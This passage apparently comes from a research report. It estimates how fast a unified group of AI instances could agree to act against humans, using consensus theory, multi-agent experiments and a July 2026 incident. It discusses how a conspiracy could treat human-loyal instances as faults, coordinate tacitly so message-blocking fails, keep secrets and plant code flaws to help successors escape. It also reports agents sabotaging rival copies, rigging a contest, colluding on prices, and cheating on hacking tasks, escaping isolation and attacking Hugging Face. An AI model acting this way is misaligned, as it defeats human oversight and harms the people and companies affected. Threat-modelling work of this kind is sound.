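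On open-ended research and engineering problems, Zarov and colleagues found that a single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes, while the groups were hiring and planning. Teams with up to two or four specialists then took a small lead, but teams with up to eight never gained a lasting one. On health questions that took less than three minutes, the group of eight took three times as long as one agent.

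Groups did much better when compared with a single agent that wrote as many tokens. Across 12 tests, a team of up to eight specialists reached similar scores in about a third of the time. So a united AI might do best to leave quick decisions to one instance and bring in others only when the question needs a lot of work. The tests used only one fairly small model, though, and the delays came partly from how well it had learned to organise.

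### When the reports come from people

Radner measures the delay in his example from the moment the firm has all its reports. For a group of AI systems deciding whether to act against people, some of the most important reports would be about what those people were doing, such as whether an engineer had noticed something odd or a company would approve a new data centre.

Suppose the group wants 1,024 such facts, and each arrives at a random time, after one day on average. If the arrival times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the last fact will arrive after about seven and a half days. If the group starts once it has 95% of them, it will wait about three days. Radner's large hierarchy, at a minute per step, would then add 11 minutes. Making each step a thousand times faster would save almost all of those 11 minutes but would not shorten the three-day wait.

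The group might already have many of the facts or be able to infer them from records. It could read the engineer's messages as soon as they were sent, but it would still have to wait for the engineer to write them.

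## Computing theory: agreement and trust among copies

The managers in Radner's model never lie, fall silent or work for someone else, but a group of AI instances could not count on that. One instance might crash, another might be taken over by hidden instructions on a web page, and another might tell its developers what the others were planning. Computer scientists have worked out how many exchanges a group of machines needs to reach agreement when some of them fail. Their results carry over to AI systems, according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), which found that teams of language models run into the same coordination problems as older networks of computers.

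### The Byzantine generals

The classic version of the problem comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several generals have surrounded an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all choose the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to trick them into a bad one. Engineers therefore say that a member has a Byzantine fault if it behaves arbitrarily, whether it is broken, hijacked or hostile. In a group of AI systems plotting against people, an instance that stayed loyal to people would count as faulty.

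If even one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones cannot be sure of acting together. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant, Ann, to attack, but the other lieutenant, Ben, tells her he was ordered to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Ann cannot tell which. She has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Ben really was ordered to retreat, and by the same reasoning he has to obey. Ann then attacks while Ben retreats.

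Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the other two has the commander's true order and one true report of it, so the majority is correct even if the traitor lies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three messages and reach the same decision.

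In general, a group of *N* members with *B* faulty ones can guarantee agreement only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

A group therefore needs at least 100 instances to tolerate 33 faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, such as when the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Agreement also takes *B* + 1 rounds in the worst case, where a round is one exchange in which every member sends its view and receives the others'. The extra rounds guard against a traitor who waits until the last moment to show an order to just one loyal member, leaving no time to pass it on. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog about distributed computing, explains Dolev and Strong's 1983 solution. Each member adds a digital signature to an order before passing it on, and in round *k* members accept an order only if it has *k* different signatures.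 With 33 faulty members, an order accepted in round 34 must have 34 signatures, so at least one is from a loyal member, who has already sent the order to everyone.

Signatures remove the need for *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, as long as messages arrive on time. They also greatly reduce traffic. For 100 members and 33 faults, the original method without signatures could require about 10⁶⁵ messages unless members combined them, while the traffic in Dolev and Strong's method grows in proportion to *N*²*B*. But signatures do not reduce the number of rounds. Another post on Decentralized Thoughts proves that the worst case takes *B* + 1 rounds even if faulty members crash but never lie.

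### From seconds to hours

In the worst case, a group of 100 instances, 33 of them faulty, needs 34 rounds to agree. At 100 milliseconds a round, which is enough for a message to reach the far side of the Earth, the group would finish in 3.4 seconds. If each round included five minutes of reasoning, it would need two hours and 50 minutes.

The methods only require members to sign, relay and count messages. Ordinary software can do this, so the instances do not need to reason between rounds. They could therefore think for five minutes, fix their votes and combine them in another 3.4 seconds.

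If the agents fixed their votes at the start, they could not learn from one another's arguments. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents answer a math problem with 17, 17 and 13. When they compare their reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 finds a mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer. With fixed votes, the group would have chosen 17.

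Members that reconsider in every round must also wait for the slowest member. If their reasoning times vary widely, following an exponential distribution with an average of five minutes, the slowest of 100 members would take about 26 minutes per round on average, and 34 rounds would take almost 15 hours.

A group would rarely need all 34 rounds, because the slowest case requires one new member to fail in every round. Someone who had secretly taken over 33 instances might be able to arrange that, but random crashes would almost never follow such a pattern. If *f* members actually fail in a group prepared for *t* failures, the minimum number of rounds is the smaller of *f* + 2 and *t* + 1, as Elsheimy, Loss and Papamanthou explain.

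Having a leader also helps a group decide quickly. Abraham, Nayak and colleagues (2021), in *Good-case Latency of Byzantine Broadcast*, calculate how quickly a group can adopt a proposal when the leader making it is not faulty. A group of 100 that is prepared for 33 faults needs three rounds of messages, even if messages sometimes arrive late. If it is prepared for only 20 faults, it needs two.

| 100 instances, prepared for 33 faults | Rounds | At 100 milliseconds a round | At five minutes a round |
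|---|---|---|---|
| 33 members fail, one in each round | 34 | 3.4 seconds | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Ten members fail | 12 | 1.2 seconds | 1 hour |
| Nobody fails | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| A sound leader proposes a plan, but messages may be late | 3 | 0.3 seconds | 15 minutes |

Members can also make some of their choices at random, which reduces the average number of rounds to a constant, regardless of how many members may fail. Designers have good reason to use such shortcuts, because blockchains, for example, need delays several orders of magnitude shorter than worst-case methods can guarantee (Efron, 2026, *Beyond Worst Case Consensus In The Era Of Blockchains*).

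These results mostly support the claim that a united AI could decide quickly. Once its members have each decided how to vote, they can combine their votes in seconds, even if a third of them are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) and *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) both found that today's language models do not reliably achieve this on their own. However, a capable group could leave the counting to ordinary software.

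### When a member goes silent

The limit of *B* + 1 rounds assumes that every message arrives within a known time. Without some assumption about timing, a single member that stops can prevent a decision forever. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) for any method that makes no random choices, even if no member lies and every message eventually arrives.

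The proof starts by showing that the members' votes cannot always settle the outcome. Suppose three members each vote 0 or 1. If they all vote 1, the group must choose 1, and if they all vote 0, it must choose 0. If the votes alone settled the outcome, then changing them one at a time, from 111 to 011 to 001 to 000, would have to flip the outcome at some step. But if the member whose vote changed at that step stopped before sending anything, the other two would see the same messages before and after the change, so they would have to make the same choice. So for at least one of these sets of votes, the outcome must depend on which messages get through and when. Fischer and colleagues then show that a sufficiently unlucky series of delays can keep the group undecided forever.

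The underlying difficulty is that a member that has stopped looks the same as one that is very slow. An AI instance that has not replied might be reasoning at length, running a long test, waiting for its user's next request or shut down for good. Agreement is still possible despite the proof, because an endless series of unlucky delays is very unlikely. If members make some choices at random, the chance that they never decide falls to zero, as Decentralized Thoughts explains.

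Real systems also use timeouts. If a member has not replied within a set time, the others carry on without it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents a way for language models to choose the best of several answers, and recommends a generous timeout because different models take different amounts of time to answer.

In the group of 100 whose reasoning times average five minutes and vary widely, a sound member would miss a 23-minute timeout about 1% of the time. Over 34 rounds, about 29 of 100 sound members would be late at least once. If the group treated them all as faulty, it would almost use up its allowance of 33 faulty members before any member had actually failed. A 35-minute timeout would reduce the 29 to about three, but every round with a silent member would last 35 minutes, and 34 such rounds would take nearly 20 hours.

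Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), avoid treating late members as faulty. They separate safety, which means that no two sound members ever decide differently, from liveness, which means that the group eventually decides. Their methods keep the group safe however late its messages are, and let it decide once delays return to normal. DISC, a conference on distributed computing, calls this approach the leading way around the result of Fischer and colleagues. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's mentions Google's file system as an example of its use in real data centres.

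In a group of 100 with up to 33 faulty members, a plan might need 67 votes. The group cannot require more, because 33 members may never reply. Any two sets of 67 members share at least 34, so at least one sound member belongs to both, and it would not vote for two different plans. The need for this overlap is also why a group with uncertain timing needs *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1 even if its members sign their messages.

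Such a group can stall, however. If its operators happened to pause 34 of the 100 instances, the other 66 would be one vote short. A group that feared discovery might then shorten its timeouts or accept fewer votes. That would risk some instances acting on one plan while the rest were still debating or had adopted another.

### Three things to check

Even a correctly counted vote is unreliable if some of the voters are not what they seem. Before relying on a message from another instance, an AI system would have reason to check who sent it, whether someone had hijacked the sender and whether the sender still shared its aims.

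A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key. A computer can check one in less than a millisecond. Some of the roughly 1,200 AI agents that organised themselves in a July 2026 incident adopted signing. But a signature identifies the sender only while the key stays secret. A company that runs an AI instance can usually read its memory, so it may be able to copy the key and sign messages in the instance's name.

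*Has someone hijacked it?* A hijacked instance still has its key, so its signatures remain valid. Lamport and colleagues allow for this by assuming that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, but that traitors can sign whatever they like and even forge one another's signatures. Comparing the instance's weights with the original would reveal a change to the model itself, but not a hijacking that consisted of a few sentences in the instance's context. Another instance could read even a long context within a minute or so, but the text that hijacked the sender might hijack the reader too.

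Odd behaviour is also weak evidence of hijacking. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes hostile agents from agents that follow the rules but give unreliable answers and may correct themselves in later rounds. A group that expelled members after their first strange message would lose some that had not been hijacked, but waiting for more evidence would take extra rounds.

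An instance might have a valid signature and be free of outside control, but have different aims from the rest of the group. In an ordinary network, the others could outvote it, and Byzantine agreement can tolerate 33 traitors among 100 members. But a conspiracy might fail if even one member reports the plan to people. The group would therefore need to determine which members it could trust before sharing the plan, and it could not use signatures to do so.

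### Would copies trust one another?

Whether this last check takes any time depends on how similar the instances' aims already are. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who doubts that a united group of AI systems will violently take over the world, expects their aims to differ because rival projects will train different models and companies will train models from the same base for different uses.

Barnett also sees no strong argument that exact copies would automatically side with one another. Each copy might have aims about itself. If two copies each aim to keep running, for example, their aims conflict when there is only enough computing power for one.

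Some writers expect AI systems to overcome such differences through their decision theory, the principles by which an agent chooses what to do. A copy might reason that its twin will make the same choice, so both do better if it cooperates. Barnett answers that coordination is hard mostly because members have to synchronise their messages and efforts without waste, rather than because of their decision theory. The experiment by Zarov and colleagues supports him, because even copies trained for a shared reward spent a substantial part of their time on coordination.

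Barnett expects AI systems to get better at coordination gradually, and to be only modestly better at it than people when people hand over control. If so, a group of AI systems would have to bargain to reach a decision, and the time this took would shrink over the years instead of vanishing all at once. People would have a chance to notice the change and respond.

People who replied to Barnett thought that the AI systems in one company would probably all be forks of one main training run, which could well give them the same values. Even if their values differed, two instances would have far more in common with each other than either had with a human. Instances that shared values would have nothing to bargain over, but they would still need to think, vote and check for hijacking, which could take anything from seconds to hours. Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate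 much better than people do, but he disputes that this follows automatically from greater intelligence.

The two sides are partly discussing different cases. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates them by imagining an AI model that plants a hidden flaw in code to help a later model escape human control. If both models have similar values by default, the earlier one can help without any deal, because the later one will pursue similar goals anyway. If their values differ, the earlier model needs some assurance that the later one will help it in return.

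A model could assure its partner by writing a commitment into its own code, where the partner can check it. Carlsmith doubts that models only somewhat more capable than people could do this. The first model would have to change its own weights in the right way, and the second would have to understand those weights well enough to confirm the promise. If the methods did not exist, the models would have to invent them, which could take much longer than any negotiation. Superintelligent systems might find it easy.

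How much time a group of AI systems saves by being unified depends heavily on whether its members share values by default. Carlsmith expects a model's values to be much closer to those of its successor, or of a similar model from another company, than to those of a given human. But he adds that different training might make models' motives diverge more than people's do. The values also have to be similar in the right way, because two models that each have the goal of getting computing power for their own projects have similar values but are rivals.

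### Alliances between rivals

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that even rival AI systems might ally with each other. He compares them to two colonial powers that a tribe tries to play against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they understand each other far better and meet far more often. Each finds out what the tribe has offered the other, and they divide its land between them. Ruthenis expects AI systems to exclude people in the same way, because they can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with people.

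On this view, bargaining takes time, but little by human standards. Two AI systems that exchanged an offer every five minutes could do so about 2,000 times between weekly meetings with people. They could also leave some questions for later. Ruthenis suggests that they might wait until people were no longer an obstacle before creating a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their aims, much like the mergers Dai describes. To commit to an alliance, they would only need to trust that they could divide the gains afterwards.

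However, more exchanges do not guarantee a deal, and they give each side more chances to demand better terms or look for another partner. A commenter objected that AI systems that partly share human aims would probably form a coalition with people, and that the others would then form an opposing one. Each AI system would have to work out which side to join, and approaching a member of the other coalition by mistake could expose the plan. Fear of exposure could easily slow the talks more than exchanging offers would.

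### Choosing alike without a message

AI systems might also coordinate without communicating. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. He argues that capable reasoners should arrive at similar methods of reasoning, so each could predict what the others would do and act on it. Exact copies would have an even better basis for predicting one another. Such a group would need no rounds of communication, so its decision latency would be only the time its members took to think. Blocking messages between instances, which another commenter proposed as a safeguard, would not stop this.

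Carlsmith points out that whoever acts second could break such an unspoken deal after getting what it wanted. He thinks some writers are too quick to assume that AI systems could rely on such deals while people still hold most of the power. His objection is weaker for copies with the same aims, because they have no reason to cheat one another.

A different problem is that copies may not make the same choice. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an AI agent's output is a sample from a probability distribution. Even two copies with the same context can therefore answer differently. If each of 100 copies independently had a 99% chance of choosing a certain plan, all of them would choose it only 37% of the time. Copies that could control how they were run might remove the randomness, but they would still have seen different things during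 their work.

Copies acting without communication would also have to choose the same moment. An instance that acted a day before the others might alert people to the plan, while one that waited for a sign that the others had begun would be relying on communication. The copies could each pick a public event as their signal, but there are many such events, and a copy could not ask whether the others had picked the same one. A group that can communicate safely could agree on a time in a few seconds and would have little reason to guess.

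## Experiments on groups of AI agents

In theory, a group of computers can agree on almost anything within seconds, but groups of real AI agents have often taken far longer or failed to agree at all, even when no member preferred one answer to another. However, many of the experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and most measured speed in rounds rather than minutes.

### Agreeing on a number

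*Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether a group of agents could agree on a number, which is about the simplest joint decision possible. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents each propose a number with a short justification, read one another's proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its members then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

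The researchers ran the game 600 times without traitors, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded, and most of the others ran out of rounds. The success rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. It was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one.

Some groups received a warning that they might include traitors, although none did. Groups of the larger model succeeded 59.1% of the time with the warning and 75.4% of the time without it, and the warning alone doubled the time they took to converge. Members of a real conspiracy would have more reason to suspect each other than these groups did.

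Adding even one real traitor to a group of eight honest agents made the group succeed far less often. The traitors often kept a group from agreeing on anything, but they rarely led it to a false agreement. An instance that stayed loyal to people might likewise delay a hostile group without having to persuade it.

A very short program would prevent most of these failures. If every member sent out its number and then adopted the lowest one, an honest group would agree after a single round. Anand and Pappas tested a slightly more elaborate rule on groups of 15 honest agents that ran Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Adding six traitors brought each group to 21 members, more than the 19 that Byzantine agreement requires, but the groups failed in all 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

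The researchers then added a filter from classical distributed computing, which hides the highest and lowest proposals from each agent before it chooses. Nearly all groups then agreed within ten rounds. The filter helped even without traitors, raising success from 60% to 100% in ten trials. The traitors had orders to push towards the extremes, which made their proposals easy to filter out, and subtler traitors might get past the filter. Still, these groups seem to have failed mainly because they had no procedure for reaching agreement.

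### Larger groups and better models

A unified group of AI systems might have thousands of members. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied whether large groups can settle on one of two options when there is no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw all the others' current choices and then made its own. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement within about ten turns per agent, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

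For most models, the majority had less influence on each member as the group grew. Below a critical size, the time to agree rises only with the logarithm of the number of members. Above it, the time rises exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the critical size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

That limit has probably disappeared for the best models. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the test and found no critical size for Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese model GLM-5.2. GPT-4o still had one, but Itkin estimated it at about 900 agents, much higher than the original 80. The weaker models were misreading long lists of opinions when the majority was slim. GPT-4o's limit also disappeared when Itkin told it how many agents supported each option.

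Models also differ in how readily they change their minds. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far an agent moves towards another's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro closed 43% of the gap, GPT-5.5 closed 18% and Claude Opus 4.8 closed 15%. Suppose two copies start 50 points apart and each closes the same share *g* of the gap in every round. Then

gap after *n* rounds = 50 × (1 − 2*g*)ⁿ.

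Two copies of DeepSeek would be within a point of each other after two rounds, two copies of GPT-5.5 after nine, and two copies of Opus 4.8 after eleven.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured 73,080 exchanges with eight small open models and found that agents sometimes moved away from a peer's opinion. It then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured patterns. In the simulations based on four of the eight models, the population became confident of false claims. A model that is slow to adopt its peers' views takes longer to agree, but it may also be harder to mislead.

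### From rounds to minutes

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* reports how many rounds agents need to reach agreement and how long each round takes. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answered questions, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers until they converged. Multiplying the number of rounds by the time per round gives a rough estimate of the total time.

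| Type of question | Rounds | Total at the median model's pace | Total if every round waits for the slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 2.0 | 9 seconds | 30 seconds |
| General knowledge | 2.3 | 13 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 4.1 | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |

The hardest questions took twice as many rounds as the easiest, but the wait for the slowest model in each round was 24 times as long. Most of the extra delay therefore came from the models' thinking time, which faster chips would reduce.

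A group can also save time by not waiting for everyone. The researchers built a system that stops as soon as enough agents agree and cancels the others' work. With commercial models, this cut the average time on competition problems from 72.5 seconds to 26.4, with little loss of accuracy. But on school arithmetic, groups that stopped at the first sign of agreement were right 85% of the time, compared with about 98% when the agreement had to last for two rounds.

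Extra members added little delay. Going from three to seven copies of Qwen3-8B made the process 23% to 33% slower, depending on the questions.

Current models can take a turn in a conversation within seconds. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which agents talk and act without waiting for one another, GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest model, with a median turn of 2.4 seconds, and Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds. Ten rounds at those speeds would take 24 to 87 seconds.

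### When each member knows something different

Ten rounds may not be enough if the members have to combine what they know. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) comes closest to repeating the number game on late-2026 models. Four agents estimate how many workers a business will need in each of three roles. Each agent has one private fact about the coming week, and the correct answer depends on all four facts. The agents state their estimates in each of ten rounds, and the median becomes the group's decision. Gao counts a run as successful if the median is within one worker of the correct answer for every role and the agents' estimates are also within one worker of one another.

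When the agents explained their estimates, 36.7% of the groups had succeeded by the second round and 91.7% by the tenth. When they exchanged only numbers, 3.3% succeeded.

A harder version had six agents. Two of them held different descriptions of the same contract, and a third knew of a new contract that another agent knew had since been cancelled. The success rate rose only from 31.3% in the second round to 38.3% in the tenth. Results varied widely between models.

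| Model | Successful runs, four separate facts | Successful runs, overlapping facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model, so the difficulty is not limited to small models. But Gao never told the agents to agree, and had them do little reasoning. In 30% of the harder runs, the median was correct but the agents still disagreed. A group that adopted the median would have been right 68.3% of the time.

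Discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favour the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. People make the same mistake because their discussions tend to dwell on what everyone already knows.

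A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. A unified group would therefore do better to gather the facts in one instance than to debate, if its members know which facts to send.

Identical copies that already have the same facts may gain nothing from discussion, so they could skip it and let one copy decide. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of three small models discussed questions such as how many disks a jar held or how good a research paper was, exchanging short messages for at most ten rounds. Groups that mixed models from three companies became more accurate, but groups of three copies did not.

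### Copies with conflicting orders

Copies of one model can also start with different goals. Anthropic told three copies to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The copies soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised their malicious code as a rival's.

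Anthropic ran 120 conflicts per model, each lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, meaning all three copies accepted some resolution. Most conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or a Mythos model ended within two hours. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved, and many of their other conflicts ended when one copy locked the rest out. Some of the Mythos truces also began with a lockout, which the winner later reversed.

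In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The losers gave up, even though this meant abandoning their orders. In one run the contest was not entirely fair, because the copy working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Two hours is very fast for a human organisation but very slow compared with what Critch describes. A model that writes 20 times as fast as people speak can produce as many words in two hours as a person could say in a 40-hour week. But the two hours include the time before the copies discovered one another and the time they spent fighting, so the negotiations may have been much shorter.

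The experiment supports Barnett's view that copies do not automatically take one another's side. It is weaker evidence about a unified actor, whose members would share a goal from the start. Also, in many of the truces, the copies explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, an advantage that a conspiracy against people would lack.

Rivals can agree much faster when a deal benefits all of them. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, which had the same costs and were told to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This fits Ruthenis's prediction that misaligned AI systems would quickly form alliances. But a minimum price is unusually easy to agree on, because sellers with the same costs can all charge the same amount. There is no equally obvious way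 to divide control over the future.

Group loyalties can make bargaining harder. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents with labels such as GPT, Qwen and Gemma had to elect a leader. One election was still undecided in its ninth round, when a GPT agent switched its vote to unite the GPT agents. Nine rounds might take only a minute or two, so the greater danger for a coalition is that such blocs could prevent a decision altogether.

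### Choosing alike without talking

The AI sellers in Anthropic's experiment colluded even without a private channel, by matching one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. They had many rounds to watch each other. If a group could act only once, its members would have to make the same choice on the first try.

Copies of a model can sometimes reach the same decision without negotiating. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) simulated groups of two to six robots that each had to reach a different place on a map. When several robots wanted the same place, each robot's own copy of the model named the robot that should get it. In 8,511 such conflicts, copies of five of the seven open models agreed more than 90% of the time at the first attempt. Copies of Gemma 4 12B agreed 99.0% of the time, and copies of Llama 3.1 8B only 60.6%. The conditions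 favoured agreement. The copies saw the same information, had exchanged their preferences beforehand and ran on a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, and most conflicts involved only two robots.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested several models on about 750 scenarios, running each scenario five times with the models' ordinary randomness left on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action all five times in 92.7% of the scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 61.4%.

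Some situations require copies to make different choices, as when they divide up work. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* by Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), two copies of a model played a single round of various games without communicating. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best possible joint result in many of the games. Several small models did very badly when the two copies had to choose different actions, because both copies reasoned the same way and chose the same action. Small models also did poorly in games with four to six players. The study did not test the two stronger models in those games.

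Anthropic saw a similar problem in a group that could communicate. When 30 agents began a software project at the same time, 18 gave their part of the work the same name. This similarity would help copies pick the same plan independently, but they would probably still need messages to divide the tasks.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that extra reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and often just broke ties arbitrarily. Using larger models helped more consistently. A group that could not communicate would therefore gain more from better models than from faster ones.

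### Problems that belong to nobody

Even a group with one goal can be slow to act if each member assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of one manager and eight coders, all copies of a Claude model.

In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both with the patients in the test. A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36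 for Opus 4.7, but five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

Better models did not always do worse in teams. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

The researchers used another model to read the agents' records and find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but much less in the news task.

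Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was 32 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure delays, but a group can lose time before anyone starts to think about a problem if no member takes responsibility for it. A united AI could largely avoid this by appointing a lead for each kind of problem, which takes a few messages, but it would have to anticipate the kind of problem. The effect may be weaker in groups that talk freely, since the coders in the basic set-up could not message one another.

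Leaders helped in another experiment. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) simulated groups that shared a limited resource. Those with elected leaders were 55.4% better off on average than those without, and lasted more than twice as long.

But a leader does not solve every problem that comes with a larger group. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. To change the shared code, an agent had to submit its change and get it merged into the main version. Larger groups merged a smaller proportion of their changes, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With these two models, groups of 80 submitted 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

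Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Keeping to separate files would not help a group choose a single plan. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files widely and merged most of its work.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents in March 2026. The models of the time largely failed to coordinate in groups of 50 or more, even with 100 rounds of messages. Better tools have since made larger groups more useful. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) gave agents an improved shared workspace. On a research task, eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent working alone, or about two-thirds as many turns each. If they worked in parallel, the group would therefore finish in about two-thirds of the time. The quality of the work also improved, with the score rising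 from 38.1% for one agent to 65.3% for sixteen.

### What would change with higher stakes

These tasks lasted from seconds to hours and the agents had little to lose, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a united AI would fail to decide. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what is possible. In Anthropic's tests, rival agents acting as sellers struck a simple deal in three rounds, and copies acting as programmers fought one another for an hour or more.

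The results from small models probably overstate the delay, because those agents had to improvise and frontier models already overcome some of the limits that stopped them.

High stakes could also add delays that were absent from the experiments. Gao's agents had to find a correct answer that the researcher could calculate. A group choosing how to act against people would have no such answer, so its members would probably spend far longer on each round than the few seconds in *Four Bridges*.

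Secrecy could also make agreement harder. The agents in these experiments could explain themselves at length with no risk that someone would read their messages and shut them down. A group trying to avoid detection might send less, or disguise what it sent, and Gao's groups nearly always failed without explanations. Agents with a good secret code might do much better, but they would first need a safe way to agree on it.

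## The July 2026 case of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, divided up work and made rules for settling disputes. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike in laboratory studies, nobody gave the group a question or told it when to stop, so the agents had to notice for themselves that there was something to decide.

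*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from a copy of the agents' messages and the records of about 1,300 runs, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

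### From one message to a coordinated group

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own isolated virtual computer. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

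About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The group began with one agent stuck on an impossible task. It found that it could leave entries in the agents' shared store of software packages, and it spent seven hours looking for a way to use this to cheat on its own before it thought of leaving a message for other agents. Its request for help, posted at about 23:00 on 8 July, became the start of a message board.

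| Time (UTC) | Hours since the first message | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:00 | 3 | 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, 03:00 | 4 | The agents could work out the flag for any task |
| 9 July, 05:00 | 6 | 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages |
| 9 July, 09:00 | 10 | The chief coordinator joined |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 35 | An agent found working Hugging Face logins |
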